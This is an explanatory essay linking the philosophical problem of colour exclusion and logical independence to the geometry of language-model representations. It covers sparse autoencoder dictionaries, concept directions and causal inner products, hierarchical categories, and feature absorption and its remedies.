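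A is the proposition that the point is red, orange, yellow or green. C is the proposition that it is red, yellow, blue or white. If we move the colours to different rows, we get different independent propositions that distinguish the colours just as well. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to place eight colours in eight rows. Reordering the three columns (6 ways) and choosing whether to negate each proposition (8 ways) make no real difference, so we divide by 6 × 8 = 48. That leaves 840 rival sets of independent propositions. With four colours there are three, and with sixteen there are more than 54 billion.

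Some of these sets will look more sensible than others. Young's format, for example, starts from amounts of red, green and blue, which suits a screen that mixes colours from those three lights. But a printer mixes colours from cyan, magenta, yellow and black, and the fact that red excludes green is no reason to prefer the screen's set to the printer's.

Button concludes that Wittgenstein was right to abandon independence. An exclusion problem may have no solutions, but "if there are any, then there are too many." One of the 840 sets could still be correct without our ever being able to tell which, much as Ramsey once held that we can know nothing about the forms of atomic propositions. But an analysis that nobody could identify would do little to explain the colours we see. If we give up on finding one, though, we also lose the hope of showing that "red and green" is impossible purely because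 of its form.

### Two dictionaries for eight colours

A much more familiar description of the same eight colours uses one proposition for each colour. These propositions are far from independent, since exactly one is true at a time. A sparse autoencoder might learn a dictionary that matches either description.

Suppose a layer represents A, B and C with three directions of length 1 at right angles, so that red is the vector (1, 1, 1), orange is (1, 1, 0) and black is (0, 0, 0). An SAE with three latents, one per direction, can reconstruct every colour perfectly. If the colours are equally common, 1.5 latents are active on average, and the L1 penalty averages 1.5λ.

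An SAE with a latent for each colour can also reconstruct everything perfectly. Its red latent computes A + B + C − 2 and sets negative results to zero, so it is positive for red and zero for every other colour. At most one latent is now active at a time. Like the merged latent described earlier, the red latent points along the diagonal, so it needs a value of only √3, or about 1.73, instead of a total of 3. Averaged over all eight colours (black needs no latent), the penalty falls to about 1.12λ. The loss is therefore lower with the exclusive latents, even though we built this layer out of independent features.

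The preference is quite general. The L1 penalty for reaching a vector through several latents is the length of the path, which is shortest when a single latent points straight at the vector. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, derive the corresponding result for L0, the average number of active latents. If 10% of texts are in French, 5% are about tennis, and 0.5% are both, then one latent for French and one for tennis give an L0 of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. With three exclusive latents, for French without tennis, tennis without French, and both together, a French text about tennis activates one latent instead of two, so L0 falls to 0.145. The exclusive latents give a lower L0 if the two features ever occur together. In the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every activation vector in the data, although real dictionaries are far too small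 for that.

Toy experiments partly confirm this. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) generated data from two pairs of exclusive features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Every object had one colour and one shape. The SAEs mostly learned the four combinations, such as "red circle", instead of the separate colours and shapes. When 75% of the data showed a colour or a shape by itself, SAEs found the separate features more often, but not reliably. In this very small case, there are as many combinations as features. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 100 combinations but only 20 features, and Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the separate features when the sets are large.

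We can calculate which dictionary the penalty rewards, but training may not find it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features occurred only together with a partner, which should have encouraged the SAEs to merge them. None of the 200 merged a pair, and none recovered all the features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were between 10 and 28 times denser than the true ones.

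The exclusive dictionary is better here for a person who has to label the latents. Each of its latents means one colour, whereas C covers red, yellow, blue and white, a group with no obvious common feature. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, call a code in the brain explicit if different parts of it stand for different aspects of an item, and they regard statistical independence as necessary but not sufficient for this. When the eight colours are equally common, A, B and C are statistically independent, but they don't correspond to any recognisable aspects of colour.

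A network may also benefit from keeping the colours separate. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several ways to represent coloured shapes with neurons that are either on or off. Four neurons can distinguish 16 items if each item has its own pattern, but a later neuron that takes a weighted sum then can't pick out most colours or shapes. With one neuron per item, it can pick out any set of items. The eight colours show why the four-neuron code is more limited. Suppose a later neuron should fire for red and black only. Red and black together contain one A, one B and one C, and so do orange and white. The two pairs therefore give the same total whatever the weights, so red and black can't both be above a threshold that orange and white are both below.

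Olah's preferred code for coloured shapes has some neurons for colours and others for shapes. Here the range of colours is independent of the range of shapes, but the propositions within each range are not independent of one another, since red still excludes green.

Measuring simplicity differently can reverse the preference for exclusive latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging a dictionary by its description length, the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active and how strongly. When they trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, the sparsest learned latents that looked like whole digits, and the densest learned tiny fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description had latents for strokes, which many digits share. By their formula for latents that are either on or off, A, B and C take one bit each, or three in total. Each of the eight single-colour latents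 is on an eighth of the time and takes about 0.54 bits, and together they take about 4.35.

However, the formula counts the bits for each latent as if it were a separate message. Someone who already knew that exactly one latent was on would need only three bits to learn which one. The formula gives 1.35 bits more because it leaves out the rule that colours exclude one another.

### Keeping the colours and writing down the rules

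Another response is to state that rule. Carnap (1952), in *Meaning Postulates*, was looking for a way to capture truths that depend on the meanings of words, such as "if Jack is a bachelor, then he is not married". He didn't analyse "bachelor" into simpler parts. He kept "bachelor" and "married" as basic terms and added a postulate:

For every x, if x is a bachelor, then x is not married.

Carnap calls a row of the truth table for all the atomic statements a state-description. A postulate removes the rows in which it is false, and a statement is true in virtue of meaning if it holds in all the rows that remain. For the eight colours, the full table has 2⁸ = 256 rows. We need 28 postulates to rule out each pair of colours at the same point, and one more to require that the point has some colour, which leaves eight rows. The number of rows no longer has to be a power of two, so the method also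 works for three colours or 257.

Carnap adopted this method because of relations. He says we can replace dependent properties with independent ones that express just as much, as Moss later did for colours, but that this doesn't work so simply for a relation like "warmer than". Nothing is warmer than itself, and if a is warmer than b and b is warmer than c, then a is warmer than c. With three objects there are nine statements of the form "x is warmer than y", so the truth table has 512 rows, and these two postulates rule out all but 19 of them.

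In fact they leave too many rows. Six of the 19 describe cases such as a being warmer than b while c is neither warmer nor colder than either. If temperatures are numbers, this is impossible, because c would have to be exactly as warm as both. A further postulate can remove these rows, but someone has to notice them first, whereas an independent system has no impossible rows to remove.

Carnap also shows how to correct probabilities by giving every forbidden row a probability of zero and scaling up the rest until they add up to 1. The usual SAE penalty treats red and green as independent, so if each held at 10% of points, both would hold together at 1%. After the correction, "both" falls to zero, "only red" and "only green" rise from 9% to about 9.1% each, and "neither" rises from 81% to about 81.8%.

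Carnap admits that his method makes theorems and calculations more complicated, and that it needs a new basic notion, the meaning postulate, which is defined for each language only by a list. The method lets us keep the words we understand, but it gives up the explanation that the *Tractatus* sought. "Red excludes green" now holds because it is on the list, and no deeper analysis shows why it had to be there.

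For Carnap, what goes on the list is "not a matter of knowledge but of decision". Someone who designs a language can decide whether "raven" should imply "black" without studying ravens or English usage. But whether a neural network's raven feature can be active without its black feature is a fact about the network and the texts it reads, so researchers have to find it out. Looking for such rules could also be a lot of work, since the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents and therefore about 580 trillion pairs to check.

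## Gender, language and "animal": concept directions that are meant to vary freely

Researchers can start from a few concepts that plainly vary freely, rather than search a huge dictionary for hidden rules. For example, a word for a monarch can be male or female and English or French, and all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) built a theory of concept directions on examples like this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A concept direction is a line in activation space along which a model supposedly varies one concept. In their theory, freely varying concepts have directions at right angles to each other.

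### Concepts defined by pairs of words

A language model has a vector h for the text so far and an output vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(h · g(y)), so the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their output vectors:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (g(queen) − g(king))

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as man/woman and king/queen for gender. A language model represents gender linearly if the differences between the paired words' vectors all point the same way. A single direction then measures how strongly the preceding text favours female words over male ones.

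They call two concepts causally separable if some output exists for every combination of their values. Gender and English/French pass because of the four words for monarchs. English/French and English/Russian fail, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. (A few spellings, such as "animal", belong to several languages, but the theory gives each word one value.)

This is logical independence applied to words, since every combination of values is possible. Male and female still exclude each other, but as two values of one concept, like the colours in Olah's code for coloured shapes.

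Not every concept fits this definition. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no word pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. King and queen, for instance, differ in gender but also in rank as playing cards.

### An inner product chosen for right angles

Ordinary angles between output vectors mean very little. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every output vector and halve the first coordinate of every h. Each product h · g(y) stays the same, so the model behaves as before. But (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), about 53° apart. We can cancel any invertible linear change of the output vectors with a matching change to h, so the model's behaviour doesn't determine which directions are orthogonal. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis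 Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same.

We therefore have to choose an inner product, a rule for measuring angles that generalises the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues choose what they call a causal inner product, which puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles. We already knew from the four words that gender and language vary freely. The right angle between them can't be evidence of this, because the inner product was chosen to produce it.

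The definition of a concept direction contains a similar condition. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, adding an attribute's direction must make that attribute more likely without changing the probability of any causally separable attribute. A vector that made the output both more female and more French would not count as a gender direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) accordingly treats causal separability as an idealized assumption. Such assumptions are common in this field. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of earlier papers use the hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools such as probes and SAEs.

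For a handful of concepts, it is easy to find an inner product that meets the requirement. The directions for "cat" and "happy" in the first section were not at right angles, but two probes could read them separately. If we use the two readings as new coordinates, cat becomes (1, 0) and happy becomes (0, 1), which are at right angles. This works for any linearly independent directions, including the directions for exclusive features such as red and green.

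Park and colleagues' experiment is more informative than this because they computed the inner product from the output vectors of the whole vocabulary of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, rather than fitting it to their concepts. They used the inverse of the covariance matrix, an operation called whitening, which rescales the space so that the output vectors spread equally in every direction. To justify this, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it is male or female. They need this statistical independence only for the list of words, so French texts could still be disproportionately about men. Even with this assumption, the theory leaves one free number per dimension, and they had no principle for choosing its value.

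They tested 27 concepts, and most of the 351 pairs were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions mostly made sense. Concepts about verb forms overlapped with one another, and capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises every noun. So an inner product computed without reference to gender or grammar agrees fairly well with our judgements about which concepts are related. One concept, the relation between a thing and its parts, had no common direction.

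Park and colleagues also added the gender direction to h for the text "Long live the". Adding a small amount made "Queen" more likely than "king", and in similar tests the odds between "King" and "king" hardly changed. At the last layer, these tests repeat the inner-product measurement and are not separate evidence that one concept can change without another. Adding a vector v to h changes the log-odds between two tokens by v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), whatever the text, so the inner products already determine every side effect on the odds.

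### A parallelogram or a tetrahedron

Free variation can also show up in a way that doesn't depend on how we measure angles. Let s be the step from male to female and t the step from English to French. If king is at the point p, the four words are at

king = p, queen = p + s, roi = p + t, reine = p + s + t

These are the corners of a parallelogram, so they lie in a single plane. The step from king to queen is the same as the step from roi to reine, and the two steps stay equal under any invertible linear transformation. Using a causal inner product only turns the parallelogram into a rectangle.

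Four categories that exclude one another, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, can be given separate directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. These points are the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, and the step from one corner to another is different for every pair. A figure like this, with k corners in k − 1 dimensions, is called a simplex. Eight exclusive categories form a simplex in seven dimensions, whereas the eight combinations of three freely varying concepts need only three dimensions.

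This gives us a kind of evidence that was missing from the dispute between Moss and Button. Four colours allow three rival pairs of independent propositions. There are also three ways to put four colours at the corners of a parallelogram, depending on which colour is opposite red, and each way matches one of the rivals. A model that arranged its colours in a parallelogram would give us a reason to prefer one analysis, while a regular tetrahedron would favour none of them. (Real words fit only roughly. In LLaMA-2, the differences between gender pairs line up with one another much better than random differences do, but they don't coincide.)

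Opposite edges of a regular tetrahedron are also perpendicular, while edges that share a corner are 60° apart. With the four directions above, the step from mammal to bird is (−1, 1, 0, 0) and the step from fish to reptile is (0, 0, −1, 1), so their dot product is zero. Two contrasts between exclusive categories can therefore be orthogonal, even though the categories can't be combined.

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied all 28 contrasts between eight European languages in three open models. Under the causal inner product, most of the 210 pairs of contrasts with no shared language were nearly orthogonal, and the paper concludes that languages are "largely separable but not independent". But English/French and German/Spanish are not causally separable in the original sense, since a French word is neither German nor Spanish. All 210 pairs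 would also be exactly orthogonal if the eight languages were equally similar to one another.

Marinov and colleagues put more weight on the departures from orthogonality, because whitening in a high-dimensional space produces near-right angles anyway. These departures follow known relationships between languages, and closely related languages lie closer together.

### Animals, mammals and the step between them

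"Animal" has no natural opposite, so word pairs can't define it. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) instead define a category by the set of words that belong to it. They look for a vector along which those words all have about the same value and all other words have a value near zero.

They prove that k exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can give them any probabilities. If mammal, bird and fish were on a single line, any push along it that made fish more likely would also change the odds between mammal and bird. The three points must therefore form a triangle. Only the model's uncertainty varies freely here, since each word still belongs to one category. Adding the mammal and bird vectors to h makes both mammal words and bird words more likely. The sum means something like "mammal or bird", so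 combining two exclusive features makes sense at this layer, even though no word is both.

Their main theorem concerns a general category and a more specific one inside it. Making animal words more likely should not change the odds between mammals and birds, or we would hesitate to call the vector "animal". It follows that the animal vector is at right angles to the step from animal to mammal. For example, we could have

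animal = (2, 0), mammal = (2, 1), bird = (2, −1)

The steps from animal to mammal and bird are (0, 1) and (0, −1), both orthogonal to animal. Mammal and bird exclude each other, but they are only 53° apart because they share the animal part. The steps are not logically independent of animal, even though they are orthogonal to it, because (0, 1) on its own would stand for a mammal that isn't an animal.

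To test this, Park and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2B model and WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words each in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each noun category's vector from 70% of its words. The held-out 30% mostly scored close to the predicted value of 1 along that vector, while random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. The predicted right angles appeared across the noun hierarchy, and the results for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

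Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, a factor of about 170. The log-odds between mammals and reptiles changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile commonly shifted up or down by a factor of two or three. The independence therefore holds for whole categories but much less well for single words.

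### Would made-up categories look the same?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these patterns appear almost everywhere. They ran the original code on nonsense categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories formed simplices and showed the same apparent orthogonality. So did animal categories when the team replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones.

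Any four points form a tetrahedron, which is a simplex with four corners, unless they lie in one plane. Finding a tetrahedron therefore tells us little about whether its corners exclude one another. A parallelogram would tell us much more, because four points rarely form one by chance. Training can also produce simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites earlier work showing that networks trained to sort inputs into classes tend to move the classes to the corners of a simplex.

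The right angles have two possible trivial explanations. One is that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically about 0.02. The other is whitening, which pushes the output vectors towards right angles with one another. If it succeeded completely, the theorem would hold for any categories at all. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of six letters. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and call a alone a "lant". If the letters have orthogonal vectors of length 1, and each category's vector is the average of its members, then

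blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The step from blegg to lant is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), which is orthogonal to blegg even though both categories are meaningless.

Kiho Park agreed in reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and a revised version of the paper added several. In one, a randomly chosen category replaces the true parent, and the right angle disappears. This rules out the first explanation, because near-orthogonality alone would not produce a right angle. If a child c and an unrelated parent r have orthogonal vectors of equal length, c − r makes an angle of 135° with r. The baseline doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a random parent doesn't contain the child's words.

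Another baseline shuffled the output vectors but kept the hierarchy, so a child category might be {dog, sandwich, running} and its parent those three words plus France, scientist and diamond. The right angles remained, which supports the critics. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so the parent's sample no longer included all the words in the child's. The shuffled vectors now gave a cosine of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero.

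If a is the average of the animal word vectors and m the average of the mammal word vectors, then a is orthogonal to m − a exactly when a · m = a · a. So mammal words must, on average, project onto a as strongly as animal words do. With shuffled vectors, a word projects strongly onto a only if it was included in that average, so leaving 30% of the mammal words out of the animal sample makes the mammal average's projection 30% too low. If the child category has a third as many words as its parent, the cosine between a and m − a is then about −0.19. With the real vectors, the omitted mammal words still project strongly onto a.

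So the reply succeeds against the strongest version of the criticism, because Gemma's output vectors do contain a learned animal direction that extends to words not used to find it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces this kind of geometry to which words occur together in text. But the direction is evidence that the model represents mammals as animals, which is a fact about entailment and doesn't support the idea that the two features are independent.

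The critics also expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but found joy words spread around zero on the sadness axis. Park objected that their plot didn't estimate a joy vector, and that estimating one gives a cosine of 0.22 with the sadness vector. The two directions are far from opposite by either measurement, and some texts make both joy words and sadness words more likely.

### Atoms defined by near-orthogonality

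*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar inner product, called the atomic inner product, to define atoms, the fundamental units of a model's activations. Atoms must be nearly orthogonal to one another under this inner product, and it must be possible to rebuild every activation vector from only a few of them.

If D is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, this inner product uses the matrix (DDᵀ)⁻¹. When the atoms are linearly independent and there are as many of them as dimensions, the inner product makes them exactly orthogonal, just as the new coordinates did for cat and happy. For larger sets of atoms, the definition allows small overlaps.

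From this they derive a guarantee that doesn't require the atoms to be at right angles. Suppose the atoms have length 1, at most K of them combine at a time, and any two overlap by less than 1/(2K − 1), which is about 0.05 for K = 10. If two different combinations gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K atoms that equals zero, but atoms that overlap so little can't cancel. Each vector built from at most K atoms therefore has only one such decomposition in that dictionary.

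Hu and colleagues score candidate units on faithfulness, the share of variance that they reproduce, and on stability, roughly the share of units for which the uniqueness condition holds. They averaged the scores over the layers of three open models:

| Units | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Latents of existing SAEs | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Atoms from their own SAEs | 99.9% | 99.85% |

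Both scores are impressive, but neither measures logical independence. Orthogonal directions for red, green, yellow and blue would be ideal atoms by this definition, even though the colours exclude one another.

The guarantee also assumes a dictionary and doesn't determine which dictionary is right. Both earlier dictionaries for eight colours, for example, meet its condition. The directions for A, B and C don't overlap, and with K = 3 the limit on overlap is 1/5. The single-colour latents overlap by up to 0.82, for red and orange, but only one is active at a time, so K = 1 and the limit is 1. Hu and colleagues prove that an SAE with the true atoms as its weights would recover them, but this doesn't rule out a different dictionary scoring just as well.

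A dictionary that memorised its data, with one latent per activation vector, would also do well. Hu and colleagues got high faithfulness only when the SAE's capacity passed a threshold that depended on the amount of data. They infer that more data contain more atoms, but an SAE that partly memorised individual examples would produce the same pattern. Their main evaluation used activations for about 20,000 named subjects, such as people and places. Using the language model GPT-5.2, with manual checks, they also judged their atoms more likely than neurons or ordinary latents to have a single meaning. That doesn't rule out memorisation, because a latent that fires for only one person also has a single meaning.

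### Changing one language at a time

A better test of independence would change one concept and look at the text the model writes. Marinov and colleagues added language directions at the last layer. The odds of particular words shifted as expected, but control over the generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context and on how the model splits words into tokens.

Interventions at earlier layers can work better. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a language direction reliably changed the output language in several model families, though the best layer varied. Removing the same direction didn't completely erase the model's information about which language it was using. So adding the direction is often enough to change the language, but the direction is probably only part of how the model represents it.

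*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering identifies a control handle, meaning a way to change the model's behaviour. Researchers would need further evidence to show that the handle is also a variable in the model's own computation, for example that it works on new kinds of text and combines properly with other interventions. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment in which a training penalty favouring orthogonal features reduced interference between them when researchers changed one. Orthogonality may therefore help with practical control, although it can't make mutually exclusive features compatible.

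## "Starts with S" and "short": when one feature implies another

Every mammal is an animal, and every token that spells "short" starts with S. In both cases a specific feature, the child, can't occur without a more general one, the parent. Spelling is easier to study because nobody disputes which words start with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used spelling to check whether SAE latents fire everywhere they should. Many don't, and they tend to miss cases where a more specific latent fires instead.

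### A latent for S that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples of naming a word's first letter, then a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs trained on this model, for the latents that best matched each probe.

In one SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of S-words on which it fires), is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead.

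Latent 1085 also carries the spelling information. The cosine similarity between its direction and the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

To see whether the model uses this, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents one at a time by setting each to zero. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the wrong ones. Ablating latent 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. The scores are logarithms of odds, so a drop of 6 makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical wrong letter. When they removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lies along the probe and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. So the model was getting the S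 in "short" from that part of latent 1085.

They call this feature absorption. It is hard to notice because researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. For latent 6510, those texts contain words that start with S, but they don't show that the latent fails to fire on "short".

Absorption may also explain why the results were uneven when the researchers tried to change the letter that the model names. They set the latent for the true first letter to zero and gave the latent for another letter its usual value. This often worked with the best SAEs, but the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, a difference the averages didn't show.

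### Why the absorbed code costs less

To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues made artificial data whose true features they knew. They gave each of four features a direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, with all four directions at right angles, and made each activation vector by adding the directions of the features present. Feature 0 was present in 25% of cases and the other three in 5% each.

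When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. In a second version, feature 1 still occurred in 5% of cases, but only together with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 then fired only when feature 0 occurred without feature 1, and the latent for feature 1 added the directions of both features. Features 2 and 3 were still independent, and the SAE recovered them as before.

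We can work out why from the loss. Let p be the parent direction, "starts with S", and c the child direction, "short", so that the token "short" produces p + c. A code with one latent for each direction has an L1 penalty of 2λ on this token. In the absorbed code, the "short" latent points along the diagonal between p and c, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ, as it did for the two features in the first section that always occur together.

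Here, though, the parent also occurs without the child, so the SAE needs a separate latent for the parent alone, and that latent must be off for "short". Its detecting direction can be p − c, because (p − c)·p = 1 and (p − c)·(p + c) = 0. With the frequencies in the experiment, the average penalty for the two latents falls from 0.30λ to about 0.27λ, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that every step towards absorption lowers the loss. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent detects p − δc and adds p, while the "short" latent detects c and adds c + δp. On the token "short", the two latents have the values 1 − δ and 1, and their sum is

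(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, while the penalty is (2 − δ)λ, which falls from 2λ to λ. However, this lets the direction c + δp grow longer than 1, which the usual training rule doesn't allow. If we keep its length at 1, the "short" latent needs the value √(1 + δ²), and the penalty becomes

(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))λ

Although this falls only to 1.41λ, it still falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so the conclusion holds. The proof compares codes within a single family and doesn't show that training will find the one with the lowest value. The evidence that training will find it comes from the toy experiment.

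Absorption doesn't depend on the L1 penalty. It also appeared in a toy SAE that had no such penalty and kept only the largest latent values. Such an SAE has a fixed number of active latents, so representing "short" with one latent instead of two leaves one more for other features.

Nor does the parent latent always switch off completely. In another version of the experiment, the strength of the parent feature varied:

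| Strength of parent feature | Strength of child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Whenever the child latent fires, it adds about 0.78 of the parent direction, and the parent latent adds the rest. A researcher who used the parent latent's value to measure the parent feature would then get 0.22 when the true strength was 1.

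Even without strict implication, correlation was enough to distort the code, though less severely. When 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, all four combinations of parent and child were possible, so the features were logically independent. The parent latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present.

### An implication becomes an exclusion

The two codes differ in which combination of latents never occurs:

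| Token | Honest: S latent | Honest: "short" latent | Absorbed: S latent | Absorbed: "short" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | on | off | on | off |
| "short" | on | on | off | on |
| "dog" | off | off | off | off |

In the honest code, "short" is never on without "starts with S", whereas in the absorbed code the two are never on together. The sparsity penalty has replaced implication with mutual exclusion, and the two latents are not logically independent in either code. No other pair of latents could be independent here, because two independent propositions need exactly four cases and there are only three kinds of token.

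The absorbed pair is closer to *statistical* independence, though. With the frequencies from the toy experiment, the correlation between the two latents goes from about 0.40 without absorption to about −0.11 with it. This fits the L1 penalty's assumption that latents are independent, but it makes the parent latent harder to understand, because "starts with S" has become "starts with S, except for 'short' and perhaps some other words".

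Philosophers met a related problem long before neural networks. In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), Carnap tried to recover qualities such as colours from a list of which experiences resemble one another. Roughly, he looked for the largest groups in which every member resembles every other. Nelson Goodman, in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), described a case where this fails and called it the companionship difficulty. Suppose two tokens resemble each other if they share a feature. All the tokens that start with S then form one group. The tokens "short", "Short" and "SHORT" also resemble one another, but they resemble every other S-token too, so the method never picks them out as a separate group. In general, it can't recover a quality that always accompanies another one. Carnap knew of such cases but assumed they would not arise.

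An SAE has more information to work with than a list of resemblances, and absorption damages the parent feature rather than losing the child, as Carnap's method does. But part of Goodman's difficulty remains. If "short" never occurs without "starts with S", the data contain p and p + c but never c alone. A dictionary with the directions p and c can rebuild these vectors, and so can one with p and p + c. If the strengths never vary, we can't tell from the activations alone which dictionary is right. The ablation experiment gives us a reason to choose, because it shows that the model gets the first letter of "short" from the same direction that the probe uses for other S-words.

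### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first identified the main latents for each letter. A letter can have more than one, such as one for capital L and one for lowercase l. They then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of those latents fired, and ablated the latents that did fire. A token counted as absorbed if one latent's effect was at least 1.0 larger than any other's and that latent's direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

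This probably underestimates the problem, since it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents absorb the feature together. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. After that, the model has already copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Its rate varied widely from letter to letter and was higher in SAEs with more latents or fewer active at a time. Changing the sparsity didn't produce a reliable detector either. Sparser SAEs tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, denser ones tended to have the reverse, and none matched the probe.

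### Making the general latents work on their own

Absorption relies on a mismatch between what a latent detects and what it adds. The parent latent detects p − c but adds p. One remedy is to tie the weights, so that each latent detects and adds the same direction. The absorbed code then no longer works, because on the token "short" the parent latent would have the value 1 and the diagonal latent √2, and together they would produce 2p + c instead of p + c.

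In toy experiments, tied SAEs recovered the true features even with ten features in nine dimensions, although their reconstructions were then no longer perfect. A real model has far more features than dimensions, so the reconstruction error could be larger. When two features' directions overlap, as with "cat" and "happy", reading one without interference requires a detecting direction different from the feature's own, which tied weights don't allow. Tying the weights also doesn't make the latents independent, because it restores the code in which "short" implies "starts with S".

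A more developed remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Its loss is the sum of five reconstruction errors, the first using only the first 2,048 latents, the next using the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.

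Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not. If the S latent fires on "short", the small dictionary's reconstruction is p and its squared error is 1. If the S latent doesn't fire, the reconstruction is zero and the error is 2. Leaving the S latent off on "short" now increases the loss, because the small dictionary has no "short" latent to compensate.

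Bussmann and colleagues used a version of the first-letter test to compare their Matryoshka SAE with a standard SAE of the same size. With 40 latents active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the standard one. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the standard one, and took about 50% longer to train.

They found the same kind of improvement in a small model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the SAE had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and the general latent no longer fired on those names. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both specific latents and a general one that still fired on the two names.

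This makes the general latents much easier to interpret, but it does so by bringing the implication back into the dictionary, since the latent for female words should now fire whenever the Lily latent does.

### The cost: feature hedging

The small dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE have their own problem, which is that mixing two features in one latent can reduce the reconstruction error. Suppose that an SAE has only one latent for both p and c, and that 30% of activations are p alone and 10% are p + c. If the latent points along p, it reconstructs p perfectly but always misses c, so the average squared error is 0.10. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent is turned about 17° towards c, where it reconstructs p slightly worse but p + c much better.

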